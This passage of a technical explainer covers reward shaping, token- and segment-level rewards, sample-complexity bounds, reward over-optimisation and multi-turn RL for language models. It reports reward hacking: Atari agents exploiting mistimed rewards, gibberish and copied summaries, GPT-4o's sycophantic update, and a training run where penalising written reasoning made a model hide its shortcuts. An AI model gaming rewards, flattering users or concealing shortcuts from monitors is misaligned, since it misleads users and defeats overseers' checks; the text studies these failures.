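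Potential-based shaping satisfies this condition. It assigns a number $\Phi$, called the potential, to every state and gives the change in potential at each step as a reward. In the Bergen example, the starting model's average score is 0.5 at the prompt and 1.25 after "Yes", and "Yes, often" scores 2. With these numbers as potentials, "Yes" and "often" each receive a reward of 0.75. The total reward is always the final score minus 0.5, so the ranking of the responses stays the same.

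If training used the potential itself as the reward, a model could collect 1.25 repeatedly by adding words that leave the potential unchanged, like Marklund and colleagues' machine that prepares forever. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves more generally that the advantage function of any policy is a safe step reward, while a Q-function can lead to a worse policy.

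### Spreading the score over the tokens

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) splits the score among tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each token. Each token receives a share in proportion to its weight in the last layer, at the point where the model computes the score. If the score is 2 and "often" has 70% of the attention, "often" earns 1.4. This takes almost no extra computation.

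They compared these shares with equal shares for all tokens and with ordinary PPO. The table gives the average reward during training:

| | Score at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Reddit summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA (7 billion parameters) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

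In the dialogue task, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's responses to the ordinary PPO model's 69% of the time. But splitting the reward equally among tokens, which gives no information about which tokens mattered, produced most of the gain in reward on this task.

Chan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they forced the film reviews to be longer. When the score came only at the end, more training runs failed as reviews grew from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, but training stayed stable when the score was split equally across tokens. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from how PPO handles a distant reward. This fits the finding that values of λ below 1 almost erase the final score for early tokens. However, the researchers did not search widely for better PPO settings.

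They also present a proof that attention shares are a form of potential-based shaping. The proof treats the final score as a function of the unfinished text, which is true only if the model always continues a given text the same way. When a model samples its tokens, the shares given to early tokens depend on what it writes later. The total is still correct, but PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onwards. With equal shares over 100 tokens, the last token gets a hundredth of the score, even if it decided the whole result.

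### Token rewards from a DPO model

Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, reinforced token optimization (RTO), rewards each token in proportion to the log-ratio of its probability under a DPO model to its probability under the reference model. PPO trains a new policy on these rewards, with the usual KL penalty and an extra score for the complete response.

They tested RTO with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, on two benchmarks in which a language model compares responses with those of a reference model:

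| | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.8% |
| PPO | 19.5% | 15.6% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 21.4% |

RTO matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data, and it kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off. But token rewards were not the only difference between the two methods. PPO learned from a single reward model with 8 billion parameters, while RTO combined the DPO model with a separate reward model with 1 billion. Zhong and colleagues suggest that two sources of reward may be harder to exploit than one.

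### Segments and sentences

A token is often only part of a word, so its contribution may be unclear until the next few tokens arrive. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives rewards to short phrases. A new segment starts wherever the supervised model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain, since the rest of a phrase is usually easier to predict than its beginning. The reward model scores each segment, and the average of these scores predicts which response people preferred, so the model can be trained on ordinary comparisons of complete responses.

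They trained separate reward models for different units and used PPO with each. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for length, with Arena-Hard win rates in brackets:

| Unit of reward | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 18.9 (25.1) | 14.9 (14.5) | 16.3 (10.4) |
| Whole response | 27.1 (31.3) | 19.4 (19.5) | 21.2 (18.7) |
| Sentence | 25.6 (32.8) | – | – |
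| Segment | 31.1 (34.0) | 26.2 (28.5) | 25.1 (30.4) |
| Token | 27.8 (27.2) | 22.5 (23.2) | 23.8 (26.0) |

Segment rewards did best throughout. On Phi-3-mini, neither sentence rewards nor token rewards were consistently better than one score per response, and Yin and colleagues conclude that finer units do not always help. On the other two models, token rewards beat the single score, so the result depends on the model as well as the unit.

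How well segment rewards work also depends on rescaling them by position, because their average varies across a response. Without rescaling, the Phi-3-mini win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, well below the result for whole responses. Using the whole-response reward model to score segments gave a win rate of only 14.4%, because that model had not been trained to score unfinished text.

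*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that human comparisons are too noisy to support precise token rewards. Its method first divides the response's score among the sentences, based on how the reward model's score changes when each sentence is replaced with alternatives. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on conversations. GPT-4o-mini preferred their model's responses in 53% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and PPO's responses in 36.5%, and the rest were ties. A version that adjusted only token shares was less stable early in training, and token-level methods could collapse at high learning rates. A version that adjusted only sentence shares was stable, but it lost to the full method by about as much as ordinary PPO did. In this experiment, sentence shares seem to have helped stability more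 than final quality.

All four methods reorganise information from comparisons of complete responses without collecting new judgements about parts of a response, so their gains must come from making the existing information easier to use. In all four main comparisons, the single-score baseline also used PPO. RLOO avoids some of PPO's problems with distant rewards, so part of the benefit might disappear with an RLOO baseline.

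### Do step labels reduce the data needed?

Real step labels would add information. Jia and colleagues ask how much an algorithm loses if a fixed dataset contains only the total reward of each episode. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals, then fills in the missing rewards and runs an ordinary algorithm. With $n$ episodes of $H$ steps, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most proportional to

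$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. They conclude that final labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. The result assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

The guarantee also depends on $C_{sa}$, which measures how well the data cover the state-action pairs that a new policy would visit. In many control tasks, covering these pairs is far easier than covering complete episodes, because different episodes pass through the same states. But in the token-level view, the last state and action together make up the complete response, so covering every pair means covering every response the new policy might give. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the model that wrote the data already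 produces good responses reasonably often.

Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that an algorithm given only totals needs a number of episodes proportional to $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. With step labels, the known lower limit is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ remains even when the dynamics are deterministic and each step has only two options. It arises because, as in the noise example, the total mixes each choice's reward with those of the other $H-1$.

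Step labels therefore reduce the number of episodes needed, but may not reduce human work. Each episode needs $H$ labels, so the total is again at least proportional to $H^4$. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reasons through 12 legal steps. Someone has to check all 12 steps instead of one verdict.

If people compare pairs of episodes, the requirement grows with the same power of $H$, but with an extra constant that can be very large when most answers are obvious.

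Learning can be much harder when an episode counts as a success only if every step is right, as in a mathematical proof. If each step in the data is right half the time, almost every episode is labeled a failure. Ren and Xie prove that the number of episodes needed can then double with every additional step. For 20 steps, their bound requires at least 262,144 episodes to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth. A strong starting model avoids this worst case. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, about 36% of its 20-step attempts succeed, compared with about one in a million for a model that gets each step right half the time.

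Such gaps can also arise in short episodes. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that collect their own data, and constructs a task with just two steps and known dynamics. The data needed grow with the square of the number of features that determine the reward if the agent receives a reward for each step, but exponentially with that number if it receives only the total.

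According to the same paper, an agent that first fits a reward model and then uses it to explore can get stuck, because it never collects the episodes that would expose the reward model's mistakes. In the worst case, no amount of data fixes this. The paper's algorithm avoids the problem by estimating rewards and values together.

### Where the difficulty went

For a single response, learning the dynamics is no longer a problem. Exploration now depends largely on pretraining, and it is still hard for tasks that the starting model almost never solves.

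Human labels are now needed to train the reward model rather than the policy. Once the reward model is fixed, the policy can train on any number of responses without further human work, but this training can't supply human judgements that were missing from the reward model's data.

Giving each response one score still leaves the credit assignment problem of working out which choices affected the score. One score is workable for responses of a few dozen or a few hundred tokens, because most tokens are predictable and sampling more responses averages out the noise. But in the simple example, the number of samples needed still grows in proportion to the number of uncertain choices. A denser reward can reduce the number of samples only if it accurately reflects which choices mattered.

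## Which failures carried over, and which are new?

In both Atari games and language models, policies found behaviour that scored highly but that nobody wanted. This failure carried over because both settings use a network trained on a limited set of comparisons to score behaviour outside that set. An algorithm that learns faster also learns to exploit the network's errors sooner. The behaviour that earns an undeserved score has changed, from repeatedly exploiting a badly timed reward in a game to writing longer, more confident or more flattering text.

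### Endless rallies and frozen reward models

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when every comparison comes from the start of training. They used simulated labels, which ruled out human error. In Pong, where a player scores when the other misses the ball, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and their rallies repeated the same sequence of moves endlessly.

The reward model had captured only part of the true reward. A likely reason is that an agent moving at random loses almost every point, so its clips rarely show a point being won. A reward model trained on these clips can learn that missing the ball is bad but not that beating the opponent is good, so no outcome scores higher than an endless rally.

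Ibarz and colleagues ran a broader test on nine games. They took the reward model from a successful run, froze it, and used it to train new agents from scratch for 50 million steps. Although this reward model had already learned from thousands of labels, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had kept learning, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

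The researchers could see the problem by plotting the model's predicted reward alongside the game score. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed.

Some loopholes came from mistimed rewards. With simulated labels, the learned reward matched the true one well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25 steps, the length of a clip. A comparison shows only that something good happened somewhere in the clip, so the reward model may give the reward slightly too early. If it rewards the player for being about to touch a key, the agent can collect that reward repeatedly by approaching the key and stepping back, without ever picking it up.

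Fresh labels closed such loopholes, because once an agent exploited one often enough, the behaviour appeared in the clips and the labeller could reject it. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, the game score sometimes dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy.

But fresh labels do not help if the labeller rewards the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout, people valued hitting the ball so highly that the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

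### Gibberish and copied sentences

The 2019 language experiments ran into both problems: a score that broke down on unfamiliar text, and labellers who rewarded the wrong thing.

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model, without a KL penalty, to write text that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews would rate as positive. The average score reached 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. But the text was gibberish that strung together words such as "instantly" and "easily", and the model wrote the same text for different input excerpts. A bonus for more random output made the gibberish more varied but no more readable. The classifier was trained on real reviews, so it had no examples of how to score a meaningless list of cheerful words.

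In the summarisation tasks, the KL penalty kept the text readable, but the model learned to copy. The table shows how often its summaries copied whole sentences, and how many of 30 summaries the researchers judged accurate:

| | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Supervised training only | – | – | 8 | 19 |
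| Supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |

Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. This explains part of the result, but not why labellers preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human-written summary 97% of the time. That preference fits the researchers' suspicion that labellers favoured copying because it was quick to check.

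The gibberish showed that the reward model scored unfamiliar text wrongly, but the policy could have learned to copy even if the reward model had predicted the labellers' choices perfectly. The remedy for copying was to instruct and supervise the labellers better, and the next summarisation project did both.

### How over-optimisation grows

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty to measure the effect of optimising harder. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with human preferences.

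The same happened with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary. Optimising ROUGE stopped helping sooner, and at a lower quality, than optimising a reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained with human feedback.

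Human judgements are too expensive for hundreds of such measurements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a large reward model. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, and its scores defined what counted as a good response. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised responses against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

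The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For policies trained with PPO, the change in gold score followed

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient α sets the size of the early gain, and β (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty) sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With larger proxies, β was smaller, while α hardly changed. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an illustration gives these values:

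| KL divergence | $d$ | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.8 |

Quality peaks at a divergence of about 20. At 148, the policy is no better than before training, although its proxy score may still be rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the gain falls to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

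Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Here the formulas were

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence is 1.8 for 16 responses, about 6 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula for the gold score using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it still held at 60,000.

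One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers:

| Best of | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

When there were more responses to choose from, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado above the correct answer, the sponge. The gold score rose again with the pothole answer, because results for a single question do not follow the average curve closely. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so its scores can be wrong too.

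Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations for the curve. One is noise. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality. Choosing responses with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, and quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy score. Noise of this kind slows improvement but never makes quality fall.

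They attribute the fall mostly to responses that differ too much from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, a proxy may score a very long answer highly even though the extra length no longer helps. The endless rallies in Pong have a similar explanation.

New labels should therefore help with text as they did in Atari. If training runs for $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at $d = 10$ from 0.8 to 6.3. This assumes that the coefficients are the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances from each round. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

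Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In their model, the qualities of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

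where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. More data help slowly. For $p = 1$, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the highest possible gain by only 11%, and justifies a KL divergence about 2.3 higher.

The formula treats similar responses as unrelated, which is a crude assumption, but it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experimental results. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

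### Why length, tone and agreement pay

An agent that repeatedly approaches a key can collect a reward each time. A language model cannot do this when each response is scored only once. Repeating a sentence helps only if the reward model gives the longer text a higher score. There is also no physics simulator with bugs to exploit, since each token is just added to the text. Labellers see the complete response, so a bad consequence cannot be cut off, as it could be in Pong if a clip ended just before the agent dropped the ball.

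A single score does not record why a person preferred one response to another. The choice may depend on whether the response is correct, but also on its length, tone, confidence and agreement with the user. If longer summaries tend to contain more of the important facts, a reward model can learn to reward length itself.

Stiennon and colleagues found a bias toward longer summaries in a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters. They asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as other people did (84.1%). When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

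Features like length and confidence are also easy for the policy to learn because they apply to almost every prompt. If they raise the score even slightly on average, the updates from different prompts push the policy in the same direction. By contrast, a fact about the weather in Bergen improves the answers to very few questions, so training seldom reinforces it.

The result is familiar to developers. Lambert describes training runs that look healthy because the reward keeps climbing, while scores on other tests peak and then decline. The model's answers typically become wordier and more confident-sounding without being more helpful, and sometimes the model repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise the reward.

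In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

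For example, suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main reward and 0 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 1. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.52. If they make up 50%, with both rewards unchanged, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.50.

OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. The trial could not replace such a test because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Buyers in the earlier experiment similarly rated the shopping assistant well until they learned how their purchase turned out.

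### What the KL penalty prevents

The KL penalty works well against gibberish. Suppose a policy always writes the same 24 meaningless tokens, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000. The divergence is 24 × log 20,000, or about 238. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 23.8 points, far more than the 8 points that Ziegler and colleagues' model received for its gibberish.

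Changing a general feature of the text requires much less divergence. If the reference model writes a long answer 10% of the time, a policy can write long answers every time with a divergence of log 10, or 2.3. The penalty is 0.23 points, so the change increases the net reward if it raises the average score by a quarter of a point. Ziegler and colleagues allowed their style models a divergence of 6 or 10. The penalty measures distance from the reference model, not whether the longer answers are better.

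A bug in the same project demonstrated this by reversing the sign of the reward. The KL term still kept the text close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write such text even when the opening was innocent. The output was fluent and, in the researchers' words, "maximally bad". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

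The penalty may not improve the trade-off between divergence and quality. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence, but not the gold score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

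The harm a small divergence can do also depends on how common extreme scoring errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if large errors become rare only slowly. Suppose one response in $t^2$ has a score that is too high by more than $t$ points. Responses overrated by more than a million points then have a combined probability of one in a trillion. A policy that writes such responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of only about 0.02 from that model, but its average score is at least 1,000 points higher.

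This is impossible if the errors are normally distributed. The argument behind Aouad and colleagues' limit applies to errors as well as to quality, so for a standard deviation of 1 the rise can be at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02}$, or 0.2 points.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty without improving on the reference model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty leads to better responses. They also found that the scores of several open reward models were consistent with light tails, so heavy tails are probably not the main cause of the over-optimisation seen so far. A more likely cause is that errors depend on the content of the response, as they do when a reward model overrates long responses.

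### Which failures come from PPO?

Best-of-n sampling helps separate faults in the reward from faults in the training. It changes no parameters and has no critic, so if a higher score leads to a worse answer, the fault is in the reward model. The tornado answer came from best-of-n sampling. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, PPO and best-of-n looked similar, and PPO reached a higher peak.

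The two methods looked very different when plotted against KL divergence, because PPO's divergence was much larger for the same improvement. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score but still add to the divergence. Two algorithms can therefore reach the same KL divergence with different amounts of optimisation.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it still over-optimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The win rate followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO, although a simple quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the balance between win rate and divergence, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse. Smaller models, and models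 with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

PPO also has faults of its own:

| Failure | Source | Does it affect best-of-n or DPO? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses become too short because the critic undervalues unfinished text | The critic | No |
| Updates to the critic damage a policy that shares its network | The critic | No |
| Runs with the same penalty end at very different KL divergences | The training process | Not best-of-n, where $n$ sets the divergence |
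| Answers become longer without becoming better | The reward or the comparisons | Yes |
| The score rises while quality falls | The reward or the comparisons | Yes |
| Summaries copy whole sentences | The labellers' choices | Probably, if it learns from the same choices |

Better engineering can fix many of the faults in the first three rows. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own network. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty at each update, raising it by up to 2% when the divergence was above its target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Changes like these do not correct the reward, and a better optimiser may reach the point of over-optimisation sooner.

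PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift from its starting point, which may help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

Policy size mattered less than expected in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization". A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence from the initial policy. The paper warns against extending this result to models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model. Its gold model, which stands in for human judgment, also could not show what happens when people themselves are fooled. The paper's example of that failure is a 2017 OpenAI experiment in which a robot hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

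### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can read a reasoning model's written reasoning to check how it reached its answer, including whether it took a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Training can make this check useless by teaching the model to leave the shortcuts out of the text. No Atari agent could fail in this way, because Atari agents did not write out their reasoning.

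*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which looked like a large improvement, but the share of shortcuts taken without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The policy gradient can cause this without any plan to deceive. If the penalty depends on the content of the reasoning, a model can avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. An update makes the tokens of a penalised response less likely, including those that mention the shortcut. A response that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it avoids the penalty, so training makes it more likely by comparison.

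Ibarz and colleagues could detect reward hacking by comparing the predicted reward with the game's score, which the agent could not alter. Many language tasks have no such independent score, so the model's written reasoning is one of the few ways to notice a shortcut. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

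## What changes when a model acts over many turns?

When a language model is trained on single responses, the episode ends before anyone reacts to the text. But a chatbot's user usually writes back, and an agent that repairs software runs commands, reads their output and decides what to do next. Each response then affects what the model responds to later, so the task is again an MDP with many steps. Critics, discounting and intermediate rewards become useful again, and training can reward a model for changing what a person does later.

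### Turns as actions

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an episode as a list that alternates between the model's text and the environment's feedback:

$$[\,l_1, f_1, l_2, f_2, \dots, l_K, f_K\,]$$

At turn $k$, the state $s_k$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the complete response $l_k$. The feedback $f_k$ can be a user's reply, a tool's output or a web page. Appending the response and the feedback to $s_k$ gives the next state. The response influences the feedback, but the same response can lead to different feedback.

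With one turn, nothing follows the response, so the MDP becomes a contextual bandit. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines ordinary RLHF as this case, with a horizon of one.

The probability of a whole conversation under policy π is

$$P_\pi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \pi(l_k \mid s_k)\; p(f_k \mid s_k, l_k),$$

where $p$ describes how the user or tool reacts. As in any MDP, the policy gradient works without knowing $p$. The KL penalty also still splits into parts. The trained model and the reference model face the same user, so $p$ cancels when we divide one conversation's probability by the other. Shani and colleagues prove that the divergence between two policies over whole conversations is the expected sum of their divergences at each turn. But, as with a search engine, the whole conversation is no longer one action.

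Agents can complete increasingly long tasks. The evaluation group METR tracks this with a time horizon, which measures the length of these tasks by how long they take people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as they differ between people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The horizons also measure human working time rather than the number of decisions in a task.

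### A question that pays off later

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a script that keeps crashing. There are four equally likely causes, and the model has three turns. In each turn it can try one fix or ask one question. A wrong fix rules out one cause, while asking for the error message narrows the four causes to two.

| First response | Chance of solving the problem immediately | Best chance of solving it within three turns |
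|---|---|---|
| Guess at a fix | 25% | 75% |
| Ask for the error message | 0% | 100% |

The guess has the better immediate result, but the question has the better final result because it leaves two causes and two turns to try them. If the model's first guess is wrong, it cannot make up for the lost turn. Guessing first and asking second gives a 75% chance of success overall, the same as guessing three times.

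The discount factor becomes a real choice when a model acts over many turns. Discounting within a response would only favour shorter text or distort the scores, but discounting between turns can represent how much the user minds waiting. If a solution is worth 1 and its value is multiplied by γ for each turn of delay, asking first is worth 0.5γ + 0.5γ² and guessing three times is worth 0.25(1 + γ + γ²). Asking first is better only when γ is above about 0.62.

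### Comparing whole conversations

In single-turn RLHF, a labeller would judge which first response is better, the guess or the question. Shani and colleagues argue that a labeller can hardly know this without seeing the user's reply and what the model does with it, so they compare two complete conversations that begin the same way.

Their algorithm, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), does not assume that every conversation has a score. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, once the KL penalty is included. In each round, the current policy produces two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the chance that one is better. The Q-function for a response is the chance that the conversation will end up better than another one by the same policy, minus the KL charges still to come. The update is

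$$\pi_{t+1}(l \mid s) \;\propto\; \rho(l \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(l \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta\, Q(s,l)},$$

where ρ is the reference model, α sets the strength of the KL penalty and η is the step size. The new policy is a blend of the reference model and the current policy, with extra weight on responses that tend to lead to preferred conversations. Shani and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the ideal policy to the current one is at most

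$$\frac{32\,H\,Q_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2\,(t+1)}$$

after $t$ rounds, where $H$ is the number of turns and $Q_{\max}$ limits the size of the Q-values. Since $Q_{\max}$ can itself grow with the number of turns, the guarantee can weaken with the cube of $H$. The proof applies to exact updates in every state. For language models, the researchers used a policy gradient with a critic that estimates one value per turn.

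They tested this on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model had to explain a topic to a student model without access to the student's learning preferences. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preference judgements in place of human labellers. For comparison, the researchers trained other teacher models on judgements of single turns. In one version, the judge rated two possible replies by their likely effect on the whole conversation, as human raters are often asked to do.

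Teacher models trained with RLHF on whole conversations beat those trained on single turns in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. A variant of MTPO beat the same single-turn models in 72% of comparisons at the smaller size and more than 90% at the larger.

The researchers also tried to remove the need for foresight by continuing the conversation from both replies and comparing the endings. With a smaller model as judge, RLHF on whole conversations still won 59% of the time against RLHF on these labels. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels became outdated because they reflected how the old policy would have continued. This also makes it harder to treat single-turn labels as judgements of long-run merit.

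Whole-conversation comparisons can work even when a numerical reward exists. In a simulated car sale with a reward based on the sale price, a model trained directly on that reward scored 58.4. MTPO, using a preference model learned from comparisons, scored 58.6, and RLHF with a learned reward scored 53.2.

### One result for several decisions

Comparing whole conversations does not show which turn decided the result. Suppose the model in the script example asks first half the time and guesses first the other half, and then keeps trying fixes. It solves 87.5% of problems. With a large group of attempts, an algorithm such as RLOO gives every token an advantage of about 0.125 after a success and −0.875 after a failure.

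Three quarters of the attempts that start with a guess succeed, so most updates make the guess more likely, although it is the worse choice. The average advantage is still correctly negative, at 0.75 × 0.125 − 0.25 × 0.875 = −0.125, but only because of the less common failures. An exact critic would reduce this noise. After a wrong first guess, the chance of success is two thirds, so the one-step advantage is 0.67 − 0.875, or about −0.21. After a lucky first guess, the advantage is 0.125. The advantage still depends on luck, but its two possible values are much closer together than 0.125 and −0.875.

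Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, show that a group average causes a further problem when an algorithm also clips its updates. In this example, success is certain once the model has asked for the error message, so no later response is better than another. Each later response still gets an advantage of 0.125, because the baseline is the average for the start of the task. This constant would cancel on average, as a baseline does, but clipping removes only some of the contributions, so the constant no longer cancels.

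They examined which algorithms are guaranteed to keep improving and reach the best policy:

| Algorithm | One turn | Several turns | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes | The critic is exact |
| GRPO | No | No | – |
| RLOO | Yes | No | No discounting |
| GSPO | Yes | No | No division by the group's standard deviation |
| SeeUPO | – | Yes | Each turn has its own policy |

The "no" for RLOO is debatable, because the paper's own analysis guarantees convergence for tasks of limited length with bounded rewards and no discounting. Many agent tasks with one score at the end fit that description, though the paper argues that these conditions are hard to meet over several turns.

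### Updating the last turn first

Hu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, designed SeeUPO to avoid both a critic and this bias. It treats each turn as a separate bandit problem and updates the turns in reverse order. Each complete attempt starts with an advantage equal to its reward minus the average reward for that task. After updating the last turn, the algorithm multiplies the attempt's advantage by

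$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(l_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(l_k \mid s_k)}$$

and uses the result to update the turn before. It repeats this until it reaches the first turn.

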